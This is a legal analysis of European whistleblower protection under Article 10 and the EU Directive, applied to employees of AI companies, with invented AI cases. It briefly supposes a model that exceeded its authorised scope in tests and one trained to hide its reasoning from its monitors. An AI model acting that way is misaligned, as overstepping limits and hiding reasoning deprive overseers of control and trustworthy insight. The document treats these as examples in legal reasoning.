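EU law treats motive differently. The Directive requires a reasonable belief, but according to recital 32 the person's motives should be irrelevant to whether they are protected. The Directive also lets people report directly to a competent authority without telling their employer first, but sets stricter conditions for going public.

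The two systems are closer on accuracy than on motive. An employee who repeats a rumour without evidence would struggle to show reasonable grounds under the Directive, much as Soares did in Strasbourg. Gawlik's position is less certain. National judges thought his suspicions were understandable on the records he had read, but he knew those records were incomplete, so an EU court might still find his belief unreasonable.

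The Directive and Article 10 treat motive differently, and the difference could decide a case. Suppose a researcher discloses accurate test results mainly to take revenge on a former manager. If the results show an infringement of the AI Act and the researcher reports them to the competent authority, the Directive protects them despite the grudge. If the results show a danger that breaks no law, the researcher will probably have to rely on Article 10, and the company can use the grudge against them.

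## Weighing the harm a disclosure causes

Halet lost in the Luxembourg courts only because the judges thought the harm to PwC outweighed the value of what he had revealed. The Grand Chamber reached the opposite result, but it told national courts to count more kinds of harm.

### From the employer's losses to everyone's losses

Before *Halet*, the Court mostly asked how a disclosure had harmed the employer. In *Guja*, *Heinisch* and *Gawlik* the employer was a public body or a state-owned company, so damage to it also affected the public. In *Gawlik*, for example, the Court considered public confidence in medical treatment.

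In *Case of Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights said that a leak from a private firm can harm private interests, public interests or both (paragraph 147). Courts must therefore consider all the detrimental effects that a disclosure "is likely to entail" (paragraph 148). The Court's registry still gave this as the rule in February 2026.

In Halet's case, the leak might make PwC's clients doubt the firm's ability to keep their financial data confidential. It could hurt the reputations of the companies whose tax returns he leaked, because the media had named them. The Grand Chamber also counted the theft of data and the breach of professional secrecy as harms.

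Some of these would weigh less against a typical AI employee. Most AI researchers promise confidentiality in a contract, but no statute imposes professional secrecy on them. A researcher who describes a danger from memory also takes no files. These are inferences, since the Court has not compared different duties of confidentiality in this way.

Luxembourg lost partly because of the wider criterion, even though that criterion should make it harder for whistleblowers to win. The Grand Chamber agreed that damage to PwC's image and a loss of confidence were relevant, but it faulted the Court of Appeal for not assessing how serious they were and for leaving out the harm to others.

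The appeal judges could have assessed the harm more fully, because the Attorney-General had told them that this was PwC's second leak within a short period, that current and potential clients might lose confidence in the firm, and that professional secrecy also serves the public. An employer can now rely on more kinds of harm, but should expect to explain each one. An AI company that told a judge only that a leak had "damaged trust" would risk the same criticism.

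Judges might count secrecy twice. Under paragraph 136, they consider what a duty of secrecy protects when they assess the public interest in a disclosure. Under paragraph 197, they can then treat the breach of that duty as a harm. An employee could object that this counts one breach twice, but the Court has not addressed the point.

### The Romanian intelligence tapes

State secrets are the hardest test of this criterion, and the main whistleblower case on them is the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013). In 1996 Constantin Bucur worked in a Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) unit that recorded telephone calls. He noticed that his colleagues filled in the register of tapped lines in pencil and sometimes left out the target's real name, the reason for the tapping or the number of the prosecutor's authorisation. Many of the targets were journalists, politicians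 and business people, especially after major stories in the press.

Bucur said he raised this with colleagues and his department head, who reprimanded him and reminded him that he had children to bring up. He then approached a member of the parliamentary commission that supervised the SRI. The member told him that the commission would do nothing, because its chairman had links to the SRI's director, and recommended a press conference. On the member's advice, Bucur took eleven cassettes of journalists' and politicians' calls. He made them public on 13 May 1996, a few months before national elections.

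Military prosecutors opened a case the next day. In 1998 a military court gave Bucur a suspended two-year prison sentence for theft, for illegally collecting and passing on secret information, and for revealing information about people's private lives. Romania's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2002.

In Strasbourg, the government argued that Bucur had spread false information, because prosecutors had authorised the tapping. Bucur replied that they had issued the authorisations afterwards to cover up the illegality, and that the documents showed no threat to national security. The Romanian courts had checked only that the authorisations existed. They had refused to examine whether there was a real threat, whether the "top secret" classification was justified, or whether the need for secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing about the tapping.

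The government also refused to give the Strasbourg Court three volumes of the criminal file, again because they were top secret. The Court held that this breached Article 38 of the Convention, which requires states to help it establish the facts. Bucur's lawyers had already seen the secret documents after promising not to reveal them, and the government could have sent a summary or asked the Court to keep the documents confidential. The Court relied instead on handwritten copies from a lawyer for another applicant, the journalist Mircea Toma. The copies showed that neither the SRI's request to tap Toma's telephones nor the prosecutor's authorisation contained any specific reasons.

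The Court asked whether the disclosure could have caused "considerable damage" to the SRI. The government had not claimed that it did. The Court accepted that the public has an interest in trusting that its intelligence services obey the law, but considered the interest in exposing illegal conduct more important. It found a violation of Article 10. APADOR-CH, a Romanian human rights organisation that supported the applicants, reports that the Court also found violations of Articles 6, 8 and 13. Changing the system took much longer. The Romanian government's *Information Note on the question of general measures* (2021) came more than eight years after the judgment.

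The Court did not consider every harm it would have to consider today. One of the cassettes contained a call between Toma's daughter, then 11 or 12, and her mother. The family complained that the SRI had intercepted and kept the call, but Bucur had also made it public. The Court assessed only the harm to the SRI and mentioned neither the family's privacy nor the theft of the cassettes. After *Halet*, both would count against Bucur. He would probably still win, because unlawful surveillance of journalists and politicians is so serious, but he would have to explain why he had not left out the child's call.

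### AI work for defence and intelligence agencies

*Bucur and Toma* suggests that a "top secret" label on an AI project would not settle a case under Article 10. The Court let states define their national interests, but it also asked whether Romania's security law had prevented judges from weighing the interests at stake (paragraph 110). A law that punished every disclosure of classified information, whatever its value to the public, would therefore be open to challenge. A government that says a leak endangered national security should also expect to explain how, in a closed hearing if necessary.

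The Bucur judgment is less helpful to someone who reveals a lawful programme, because Bucur's tapes pointed to illegal surveillance. In a case about a military AI system, the government would also almost certainly claim that the disclosure had damaged national security, and might be able to prove it.

The closer precedent could then be *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), which the Court cited in *Bucur and Toma* as a case about national security in the strict sense. A Greek air force officer had given a private company technical information about guided missiles. The Court found that his conviction did not violate Article 10, because such information can reveal a country's progress in developing a weapon. An engineer who published the design of an AI targeting system would be in a similar position, though the cases would differ if the engineer was genuinely trying to warn the public.

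Journalists have more freedom to disclose information than the employees who give it to them. In *Gîrleanu v. Romania* (2018), the Court found that Romania had violated Article 10 by prosecuting a journalist who had disclosed classified military information. According to Voorhoof, the Court criticised the authorities' negligence in letting the information leak. Employees could rarely use that argument, because they are usually the source of the leak.

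Suppose an engineer at a defence contractor finds that software for identifying military vehicles often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers at night. The engineer could tell a parliamentary committee how often this happens and that managers know about it. Publishing the test images would do more harm, because an enemy could use them to work out how to disguise its vehicles. The images would also add little to the public's understanding of the danger to ambulances.

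### Ranking AI information by the harm of releasing it

The same distinction applies to civilian AI. The table ranks seven kinds of information from least to most harmful to release, based on who would suffer the harm and whether anyone could undo it. This ranking is an inference from *Halet*, and no court has produced one like it.

| Information | Main harm from releasing it | Likely weight against the employee |
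|---|---|---|
| Summary of a safety finding | Damage to the company's reputation | Low |
| Internal emails | Damage to the company's reputation and its staff's privacy | Low to moderate |
| Evaluation data, such as test questions and a model's answers | The company may have to replace its tests, because future models could learn the answers | Moderate |
| Commercial training methods | Competitors can copy expensive research | Moderate to high |
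| Users' personal data | Loss of privacy for people who did nothing wrong | High |
| Details that would help attackers | Crimes against third parties until somebody fixes the weakness | Very high |
| Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run | Anyone with enough computing power can run the model and remove its safeguards | Highest |

Damage to a company's reputation is among the less serious harms because companies can recover from it, as PwC appears to have done. The loss of commercial secrets is harder to reverse once competitors have them, but it falls mainly on the company and its investors. PwC's clients were multinational companies, whereas a chatbot's users may have discussed their health, marriages or debts with it. A company could argue that releasing these conversations also interfered with the users' right to respect for private life under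 Article 8.

If an employee is right that a model can help people carry out serious cyberattacks, releasing its weights would give that ability to everyone who downloads them. Stronger evidence that the model is dangerous is therefore also stronger evidence that leaking the weights would cause harm. A summary of the test results avoids this problem because it can warn people about the model without giving it to them.

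The order will not suit every case. An email may contain a password, and test answers may include working instructions for an attack. Releasing one user's conversation with their consent would do much less harm than releasing a database of a million conversations. A training method may itself be the danger. If a company's training had taught a model to hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it, an employee could hardly warn the public without describing the method in general terms.

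### Selecting, redacting and summarising

The Court has never said that whistleblowers must redact documents or release as little as possible. But if judges have to weigh all the harm a disclosure causes, it should matter whether the employee could have avoided some of it without weakening the warning. In paragraph 202 of *Halet*, the Grand Chamber referred to the nature of the information and the extent of the risk in disclosing it. That wording allows this argument. The Tshwane Principles expressly require people who reveal state secrets to disclose no more than necessary.

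Luxembourg's Attorney-General noted in Halet's favour that he had handed over 16 documents, compared with more than 500 from A.D., and against him that he had done so "without reservation or restriction". The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists put all of Halet's documents online, and the Grand Chamber counted the resulting harm to PwC's clients against him. An employee could do better by asking a journalist, before handing anything over, not to publish customers' names or technical details.

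The number of documents disclosed is not decisive, since the Luxembourg courts eventually accepted A.D.'s whistleblower defence. Disclosing ten pages of users' medical questions could do more harm than disclosing a thousand pages of meeting minutes.

Removing too much detail can also weaken a disclosure. Bucur argued that nobody would have believed him without the cassettes, and an AI company may find a summary of a test result similarly easy to deny. A whistleblower could give the complete test record to a regulator or a trusted outside expert, and give the public a summary without the dangerous details. This would help with authenticity as well as harm, because the regulator or expert could independently confirm that the summary was accurate.

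Selective disclosure must not mislead people. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), the Grand Chamber held that convicting a journalist for publishing extracts from a confidential diplomatic report did not violate Article 10, partly because he had shortened the report in a way that could mislead readers. An AI employee who releases a model's three worst answers should therefore say how many answers the testers collected and how the rest turned out.

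### Setting commercial loss against a contested risk

A company can usually estimate its losses in money, but evidence of the risk to the public may be a forecast that experts dispute. The company's figure could look more reliable than it is because it seems precise. When PwC settled with Halet in December 2014, it claimed only a symbolic euro but obtained permission to register a EUR 10 million mortgage on his assets. The four joint dissenters saw the mortgage as a sign that both sides then believed the damage was very substantial, but acknowledged that this belief later proved wrong.

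PwC's business grew after a difficult year, and the Grand Chamber found no evidence of longer-term damage. An AI company that claimed a leak had ruined its business could therefore expect questions about cancelled contracts, delayed products and later revenue.

But a company can grow and still be harmed by a leak. If an AI company expected its revenue to double and it rose by only 60% after a leak, the company may have lost a great deal of money. PwC was also a large firm with many services, whereas a start-up whose only valuable asset was a secret training method might never recover if the method were published.

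A judge should also ask why the company lost money. If customers left because they learned that a product was dangerous, the loss came from the danger as much as from the disclosure. If a competitor copied the company's training method, the loss came from the release of a secret that the public may not have needed to know. The second kind of loss should count more against the employee. The Court has not drawn this distinction, but without it, a company could gain legal protection because its product was so dangerous that customers would leave if they knew.

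Putting the public risk into money would not solve the problem. Suppose a leak costs a company EUR 50 million, and the employee believes it prevented a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the public EUR 10 billion. The expected public loss is EUR 100 million, twice the company's loss. If the company's expert puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected public loss falls to EUR 10 million and the company has the better argument. The two losses are equal at 0.5%, and nobody can estimate the probability of a new kind of accident that precisely.

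The Grand Chamber did not attempt such a calculation in *Halet*. A judge in an AI case could instead compare the evidence for each side's claims, how serious and reversible each harm would be, and whether the people at risk could have protected themselves without the disclosure. A documented test failure that threatened hospital patients should outweigh a few months of lost sales, even if experts disagreed about the exact probability of an accident. A speculative warning would weigh much less against the permanent loss of a valuable trade secret.

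The result could also depend on whether harm is assessed as it appeared at the time of the disclosure or with hindsight. Paragraph 148 refers to the harm that a disclosure is "likely" to cause, which suggests looking at what was foreseeable when the employee spoke. But the Grand Chamber also relied on PwC's later growth, which Halet could not have known about in 2012. This helped Halet, but the same approach could count against an employee whose company unexpectedly collapsed after a careful and limited disclosure. It would be fairer to judge the employee by the harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and to use later events mainly to test the company's claims about its losses.

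## What penalties count, and what a successful claim brings

After weighing the public interest against the harm, a judge must consider the last of the Guja criteria, the severity of the employee's punishment. Severity can decide a close case, but it is a poor guide to what the employee will recover. The Court's awards are small and come years later, so most employees have more to gain from using Article 10 in a national court.

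### How the Court assesses a penalty

In paragraphs 149 to 154 of *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights explained what makes a penalty severe. Dismissal without notice is the heaviest penalty in labour law. It damages the employee's career and also has a chilling effect, which the Court regards as a harm to society as a whole.

A criminal conviction is among the most serious interferences with free speech, and the conviction itself may matter more than the sentence. Halet was fined EUR 1,000, when the judges could have fined him between EUR 251 and EUR 5,000 and imprisoned him for up to five years. The Grand Chamber still found his conviction disproportionate because it could deter other whistleblowers. It cited no evidence that anyone had kept quiet because of the case, so an applicant does not seem to need proof that someone was actually deterred.

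The Court accepts in paragraph 152 that a disclosure may legitimately be a crime, depending on what the person revealed and which duty of secrecy they broke. An employee of an AI company who published working instructions for a cyberattack could therefore face charges.

Several penalties for the same disclosure can also be lawful. In *Wojczuk*, the Court did not think that a conviction and the combined financial penalties had a chilling effect. But judges must consider the penalties together. The Grand Chamber did this with Halet's fine and dismissal, even though PwC had dismissed him with notice. It did not mention the mortgage on his assets, which might frighten a colleague more than the fine.

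### Punishable speech and an excessive sentence

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Marchenko v. Ukraine* (2009) shows how this criterion can help someone who went too far. Mykhaylo Marchenko taught at a boarding school for children with language disorders and led a trade union branch there. In 1997 he wrote to public auditors and prosecutors, accusing the school's director of taking humanitarian aid, video equipment and bricks. The auditors found shortcomings in how the school handled the aid and the bricks, but no evidence that she had taken any. After prosecutors declined to open a case against her, union members picketed the district administration with placards, one of which told the director and her deputy to keep their "sticky hands off the disabled children".

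In 2001 a Ukrainian court convicted Marchenko of defamation for both the letters and the picket. It gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence, fined him 200 hryvnias and ordered him to pay the director 1,100 hryvnias in damages and legal fees.

The Strasbourg Court held that Ukraine should not have convicted the applicant for the letters, because he had written to the competent authorities on his union's behalf and supplied supporting material. It accepted a conviction for the picket, because the placards stated serious accusations as facts without enough proof. But it did not accept the suspended prison sentence. This was an ordinary defamation case about a matter of public interest, and the conviction remained on his record.

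An AI researcher who overstated a danger in public might make a similar argument. A national court could be entitled to order a correction or modest damages, but not necessarily damages that would bankrupt the researcher.

### The dissenters' view of the sanction criterion

The four joint dissenters in *Halet* did not think the penalties were severe. They compared Halet's dismissal to a divorce "by mutual consent", because he had admitted the leak and agreed to a settlement before PwC dismissed him. They thought the fine could seem disproportionate only to someone who had already decided that Halet deserved no criminal penalty. In their view, the majority had therefore stopped treating the sanction as a separate criterion and made it part of the balance between public interest and harm.

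The majority's wording in paragraph 205 supports them. The majority found the conviction disproportionate "especially bearing in mind" the result of that balance. A court that has decided that the public interest prevailed would probably find any criminal penalty disproportionate.

The severity of the penalty can still make a difference when the employee loses on the other points, as Marchenko partly did. But a severe penalty does not guarantee success for an employee who has made a serious mistake. Gawlik was dismissed without notice and still lost. A state that has misjudged the public interest is unlikely to win just because the penalty was mild.

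### Lost shares and other penalties at AI companies

The Court does not appear to have ruled on whether a whistleblower's loss of shares counts as a penalty. Paragraph 153 of *Halet* lists professional, disciplinary, civil and criminal consequences, which is broad enough to include it.

Employees usually lose unearned shares when the job ends, so that loss is a consequence of the dismissal. Cancelling shares that an employee has already earned is a separate penalty and should be harder to justify. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that had allowed it to cancel the earned shares of departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and said it had never used those terms.

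Suppose a researcher earns EUR 200,000 a year and holds EUR 1 million in shares. If the company dismisses the researcher with three months' notice and cancels the shares, the notice pay is worth EUR 50,000 and the lost shares 20 times as much. A judge who looked only at the dismissal would conclude that the company had been fairly lenient. Colleagues with similar shares would probably disagree, and the chilling effect depends on how they see the penalty.

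A company could point to the large contractual penalty the Court accepted in *Boronyák*, though that case did not involve whistleblowing. The value of the shares may also be disputed, because many AI companies are not listed on a stock exchange. The researcher should keep the share agreement and any recent offer to buy employees' shares, since an offer would show what buyers were willing to pay.

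### From a national court to a payment

A whistleblower must challenge a penalty in the national courts before applying to Strasbourg, and this can take several rounds. Aghajanyan won once and then lost five times before he could apply. National deadlines can be very short. In Germany, an employee normally has three weeks to contest a dismissal.

The deadline for applying to Strasbourg is four months from the final national decision, or six months if that decision came before 1 February 2022. Aghajanyan's application and both of Guja's would have missed the four-month deadline if it were counted from the dates of the final rulings, two of them by less than two weeks. The period normally starts when the applicant learns of the decision, so the applicants may have had slightly longer than these dates suggest.

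A Strasbourg judgment against the state does not annul the dismissal or order the company to do anything. The state usually has three months from the date the judgment becomes final to pay any award, after which it owes interest. The table covers six of the cases, with the wait measured from the first penalty. The figure for Heinisch comes from the Humanistische Union.

| Case | First penalty | Strasbourg judgment | Wait in years | Award for damage | Award for costs |
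|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guja* | Dismissal, March 2003 | February 2008 | 4.9 | EUR 10,000 | EUR 8,413 |
| *Marchenko* | Conviction, June 2001 | February 2009 | 7.7 | EUR 1,000 | EUR 50 |
| *Heinisch* | Dismissal, February 2005 | July 2011 | 6.4 | EUR 15,000 for both | |
| *Guja (no. 2)* | Second dismissal, June 2008 | February 2018 | 9.7 | EUR 10,000 | EUR 1,500 |
| *Halet* | Dismissal, December 2014 | February 2023 | 8.1 | EUR 15,000 | EUR 40,000 |
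| *Aghajanyan* | Dismissal, May 2010 | October 2024 | 14.4 | EUR 4,500 | EUR 1,600 |

Halet received everything he had claimed for damage, but his total award of EUR 55,000 was about EUR 22,000 less than the EUR 77,309 he had claimed for legal costs.

The European Court of Human Rights is often reluctant to compensate financial losses. Aghajanyan asked for EUR 15,970, the salary he would have earned before reaching retirement age in 2016. The Court refused because it saw no causal link between the violation and the loss. It did not explain further, but it had faulted only the Armenian judges' reasoning, not the dismissal itself. Marchenko could not recover his fine or the damages he had paid either. In both of Guja's cases, the Court found the dismissal itself unjustified and compensated him for financial loss as well as distress.

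An AI researcher who claimed the value of lost shares could face the same difficulty as Aghajanyan. If the Court criticised only the national judges' reasoning, it might award a few thousand euros for distress and nothing for shares worth hundreds of thousands.

### Reopening the case, and Guja's second dismissal

A successful applicant may recover more by returning to the national courts. Article 46 of the Convention requires the state to pay any compensation awarded and, as far as possible, to put the applicant in the position they would have been in without the violation. The Committee of Ministers supervises this, and in 2000 it recommended that states allow their courts to reopen cases after a Strasbourg judgment. The state chooses the means, and it need not restore the applicant's position where that is impossible or would impose a wholly disproportionate burden. Reopening a case against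 a private company may be particularly difficult, since the company was not a party in Strasbourg and can argue that it was entitled to rely on the final national judgment.

Reopening a case can get a whistleblower reinstated, but an employer can frustrate that result, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. the Republic of Moldova (No. 2)* (2018) shows. In May 2008, three months after Guja's first victory, Moldova's Supreme Court ordered the Prosecutor General's Office to give him his job back. Guja said that the next day the Prosecutor General asked him to resign and, when Guja refused, replied that he "had enough wits to force him to do that".

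On 5 June the Prosecutor General signed the order reinstating Guja and awarding him his unpaid salary. The same day, he asked the trade union to approve Guja's dismissal. By Guja's account, he had no office, no tasks and no badge, and had to wait outside each morning until a superior let him in. On 16 June the Prosecutor General's Office dismissed him under a law that let new heads of public bodies replace their predecessors' personal staff, although the Prosecutor General had taken office in 2007. Nobody else there had ever lost their job under that law.

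The Moldovan courts upheld the dismissal. They checked that the union had agreed and that the law applied, but ignored Guja's claim that the office was retaliating against him. He applied to Strasbourg in October 2009, but the Court did not notify the Moldovan government of the application until May 2016. The government argued that only the Committee of Ministers could decide whether it had carried out the first judgment. The Court agreed that this was the Committee's task, but held that the second dismissal raised a new issue that the Court could examine.

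In February 2018 the Court found that the dismissal had "all the characteristics of another act of retaliation". It relied on the timing, the unusual choice of law and the government's failure to produce evidence that should have been easy to find, such as a copy of the badge. It added that an employer who reinstates someone may still dismiss them later for a justified and unrelated reason.

That October the Curtea Supremă de Justiţie (2018), Moldova's Supreme Court, set aside its 2009 ruling and reopened the case. Guja was asking for his job back and for his average salary since the second dismissal. This was more than 15 years after he sent the letters to the newspaper.

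An AI company that had to take a researcher back could cut their post in a reorganisation a few weeks later. The researcher should keep dated records of their access and tasks, and of how the company treats colleagues in similar posts.

### The United Kingdom

Employees in Britain can rely on Article 10 without waiting for a Strasbourg ruling, because British courts apply the Convention through the Human Rights Act 1998. According to *Case Law Update*, a note on *Aghajanyan* by the British law firm Rollits, an employee cannot sue a private employer simply for breaching Article 10, but can argue that a dismissal was unfair because it breached that article.

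The Employment Rights Act 1996 gives many whistleblowers a more direct claim. Section 43B covers a disclosure if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it shows that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The Act lists this separately from crimes and breaches of legal obligations, so the conduct causing the danger can be lawful. The conditions are stricter for going to the press than for telling the employer or a regulator.

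This is a better fit for a warning that an AI model could help people make weapons than for a warning that it could distort an election. Forecasts raise another difficulty, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) read "likely" in this section as more probable than not. A company could argue that a 10% chance of a serious accident does not meet that standard. The worker could reply that exposing people to such a risk already endangers them, even if an accident is unlikely. Article 10 would support the worker's reading, because British courts must interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible.

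The Supreme Court used that duty in *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019). Claire Gilham, a district judge, said she had suffered detriment after raising concerns about cost-cutting, including poor courtroom security and excessive workloads. The Act seemed to exclude her because she held a judicial office and had no contract. The Court held that this exclusion breached her Article 10 rights read with Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, and interpreted the Act to include judges. The ruling allowed her claim to go ahead but did not decide whether she had been mistreated.

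*Gilham* could help someone whose role the Act leaves out, but in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) the Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument for protecting an external job applicant.

British law also offers faster remedies than Strasbourg. A worker dismissed for a protected disclosure has seven days to ask a tribunal to keep their contract, and therefore their pay, running until the full hearing. Compensation has no upper limit, which matters to someone who has lost valuable shares. The Act also makes an agreement void to the extent that it bars a protected disclosure.

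### Switzerland and Germany

Private-sector employees in Switzerland have less legal protection. The lower house of parliament rejected a whistleblower bill for the second time in March 2020, which ended the reform. Switzerland does not appear to have passed a general whistleblower law since. The Code of Obligations limits compensation for abusive dismissal to six months' pay, and the employee does not normally get the job back.

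The Swiss Federal Supreme Court expects employees to approach their employer first, then an authority, and the public only as a last resort. Swiss courts can apply the Convention directly, so an AI researcher could ask them to relax this sequence under *Halet* if the danger was lawful and part of the company's normal business. Article 10 might change the outcome in Switzerland more than in Britain, where a statute already covers lawful dangers to health and safety.

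Heinisch's case shows that a whistleblower who wins on free speech grounds in a national court may still lose on appeal. The Berlin Labour Court ruled in August 2005 that her dismissal was invalid because freedom of expression protected her alleged role in distributing a leaflet. According to the VDW, an association of German scientists, the appeal court reversed the decision in March 2006, relying on a different reason for the dismissal, her criminal complaint. After the Strasbourg judgment, she applied to have the German ruling set aside.

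Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023, which implements the Directive, covers breaches of the law. An employee who reveals a lawful AI danger would normally have to rely on general dismissal law, interpreted in light of *Heinisch*. The Trade Secrets Act of 2019 could help if the company sued for damages. It lets people reveal a trade secret to expose illegal acts or other misconduct, if the disclosure is suited to protecting the general public interest. This exception comes from an EU directive on trade secrets, so employees elsewhere in the EU can look for a similar rule.

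### What the Directive offers in addition

People protected by the Directive are in a much stronger position in court. Under Article 21, once they show that they reported a breach and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted for duly justified reasons. The Strasbourg Court drew a similar conclusion from the facts in Guja's second case, but the process took almost ten years and he had to persuade the judges that the timing was suspicious.

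The Directive also requires member states to make interim relief available, such as an order suspending a dismissal while the case continues. The Strasbourg Court can order interim measures too, but it generally reserves them for an imminent risk of irreparable harm, such as when a state is about to deport someone to a country where they might be tortured. A dismissed AI researcher would be very unlikely to obtain them.

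Under other parts of Article 21, a protected person who is sued is not liable for disclosing confidential information if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They are also not liable for obtaining the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. Article 10 offers no such immunity in advance.

The difference in remedies gives an AI employee a practical reason to look for a possible breach before relying on Article 10. Suppose test records show that a model is dangerous and also that the company unlawfully trained it on personal data. An employee who reported the unlawful training could use the Directive's presumption if the company then dismissed them. But the Directive would protect a separate leak of the safety results only if the employee had reasonable grounds to believe that leaking them was necessary to reveal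 the unlawful training.

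## Three invented AI disclosures judged by the six criteria

The three disclosures below are invented, and so are the companies.

**Case A, London.** A safety researcher learns that her colleagues are using a model that repeatedly exceeded its authorised scope in tests. No law forbids using it. She reads the full test records and warns her managers twice, but the company keeps using the model. She then gives a journalist a 12-page summary of the results, and the company dismisses her.

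**Case B, Zurich.** An engineer at a different company has the same concern. He warns nobody and posts 4,000 internal files online, including instructions for cyberattacks and users' personal data. The company dismisses him, and prosecutors charge him.

**Case C, Paris.** A former employee says in interviews that his old company is recklessly racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He reveals no confidential facts. His contract contained a non-disparagement clause, and the company sues him for EUR 200,000.

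The table rests on the assumption that all three lost in their national courts. British judges upheld the researcher's dismissal, Swiss judges upheld the engineer's dismissal and convicted him, and French judges ordered the former employee to pay the full sum.

Case C probably does not count as whistleblowing. The European Court of Human Rights would instead apply its shorter test from *Herbai v. Hungary* (2019), which covers the nature of the speech, the speaker's motives, any damage to the employer and the severity of the sanction.

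| Criterion | Case A, London | Case B, Zurich | Case C, Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | For her, as in *Heinisch* and *Matúz* | Against him, because *Halet* accepts use of the media only where necessary | Not examined, following *Herbai* |
| Authenticity | For her, because she made the kind of check that was missing in *Gawlik* | Mixed: the files are genuine, as in *Halet*, but he did not check what they contained | Not examined separately, because he gives an opinion |
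| Good faith | For her, as in *Guja* | Uncertain: he may be sincere, like the doctor in *Gawlik*, but he was careless | For him, as in *Herbai* |
| Public interest | Moderate by analogy with *Heinisch*, and stronger if the safeguards are poor | Moderate for a few files and weak for the rest, under *Halet* | Strong, since *Herbai* protected speech on a much narrower subject |
| Detriment | Low, and probably less than in *Halet* | Very high, and far greater than in *Halet* | Unproven, as in *Herbai* |
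| Severity of the sanction | High, as in *Aghajanyan* | High, but *Halet* accepts that some disclosures are crimes | High, as in *Hrachya Harutyunyan* |
| Likely result | Violation | No violation, unless the sentence is excessive, as in *Marchenko* | Violation |
| Confidence | Moderate | High for the dismissal, moderate for the conviction | Moderate |

High confidence means only an unusual fact or a badly reasoned national judgment should change the result. Moderate confidence means a reasonable judge could decide the other way.

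### Case A: a short summary after two warnings

The London researcher fits the Court's description of a whistleblower. She is one of the few people who know the test results, she owes the company loyalty, and she depends on it for her income. In Britain she would raise Article 10 as part of an unfair dismissal claim.

Her two warnings should satisfy the channel criterion. Matúz also wrote to his television company's president and board before he published his book, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Her company might reply that she should have tried an outside authority before a journalist, but that argument would be weak if no authority had the power to stop a lawful use of the model.

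Authenticity is slightly harder for her to show than it was for Halet, who handed over original documents. She wrote her summary herself, so the company could accuse her of leaving out tests that went well. She should identify the records she used, so that a judge can order the company to produce them and compare them with her summary.

The main dispute would be about the public interest, which depends on the safeguards. If the safeguards were poor, the researcher could call the conduct reprehensible and rely on *Heinisch*, and her warnings would prove that managers knew about the problem. If the company had isolated and monitored the model, she might have to rely on the third category, whose application to private companies is uncertain.

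The harm on the other side of the balance is small, because a summary with no code, personal data or attack instructions mainly damages the company's reputation. Dismissal is a severe response to that, and a judge should ask whether a warning or a transfer to another team would have been enough. The Armenian courts in *Aghajanyan* did not ask this.

*Aghajanyan* is the closest precedent, but Armenia lost because its judges gave almost no reasoning. British judges would probably examine the criteria in much more detail, which would make the Strasbourg Court reluctant to overrule them.

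How likely the Court is to find a violation therefore depends on how the British courts reasoned. If they treated the confidentiality clause as decisive, the researcher would very probably win in Strasbourg. If they heard evidence and found that the company had contained the model safely, the Court might well accept their decision. Moderate confidence in a violation is an average of these two situations. The researcher should put most of her effort into the evidence about safeguards at the first tribunal hearing.

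### Case B: 4,000 files, attack instructions and user data

The Zurich engineer is worried about the same danger, and some of his files may prove it, but the other material he published weakens his case. Secrecy that protects third parties weighs heavily under *Halet*, and users' personal data would not help the public judge whether the model follows its instructions.

The engineer published 250 times as many items as Halet disclosed. The number alone would not defeat his claim, since the Luxembourg courts accepted A.D.'s defence for a much larger leak than Halet's. But A.D. gave his documents to a journalist, who could decide what to broadcast, while the engineer released everything to the public at once and cannot take it back.

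He probably did not know what he was publishing either. At one minute per file, reading 4,000 files would take almost 67 hours. The files are genuine company documents, but in *Aghajanyan*, the European Court of Human Rights said that employees should disclose even accurate information "with moderation and propriety".

The engineer could argue that he had no reason to warn his managers, because using the model was lawful and part of the company's normal business. *Halet* gives this argument some support. The argument would excuse him for going outside the company, but he could have given a journalist or an authority the relevant files without the attack instructions. He might add, as Bucur did, that nobody would have believed him without the originals. But Bucur's cassettes all concerned the surveillance he was exposing, whereas most of the engineer's files would be unrelated to the danger.

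The harm to users could also change how the European Court of Human Rights frames the case. In paragraph 175 of *Halet*, the Court refused to treat the dispute as a conflict between two Convention rights. Refusing would be harder here, because the engineer exposed private individuals who have rights under Article 8, and Switzerland could argue that it had to protect them as well as him.

All of this makes the dismissal easy to defend. Switzerland would mainly be at risk if its courts relied only on the engineer's contract and never mentioned the danger he had tried to reveal. The European Court could then find a violation without approving of what he did.

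The conviction is less certain. In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights told national authorities to show restraint in bringing criminal proceedings (paragraph 150), but it did not rule them out. Publishing attack instructions and personal data would probably justify prosecution, but publishing the test records probably would not, at least if they reveal a serious danger.

A Swiss conviction would be more likely to comply with Article 10 if the court separated the two, as the Strasbourg Court did with the letters and the picket in *Marchenko*. The Strasbourg Court would probably accept a conviction limited to the attack instructions and user data. It might not accept one that punished the engineer equally for every file, and a long prison sentence would be difficult to justify if nobody had used the instructions and he had tried to remove them. The Court would also consider the combined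 effect of the dismissal and the sentence.

### Case C: why harsh criticism is probably ordinary speech

The Court probably would not treat the former employee in Paris as a whistleblower, even though he worked for the company and is warning the public. It developed the *Guja* criteria for people who break a confidence to reveal something, and he has revealed nothing. Former employees can qualify under *Hrachya Harutyunyan*, but only for information they obtained through their work. Anyone who reads the company's public statements could reach his conclusion that it is reckless.

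Under this classification, nobody would ask whether he had complained to his managers before giving the interviews, and he would not have to justify a breach of confidence. But he could not claim the special protection that the Court gives to people with inside knowledge. His case would depend on the four points in *Herbai*.

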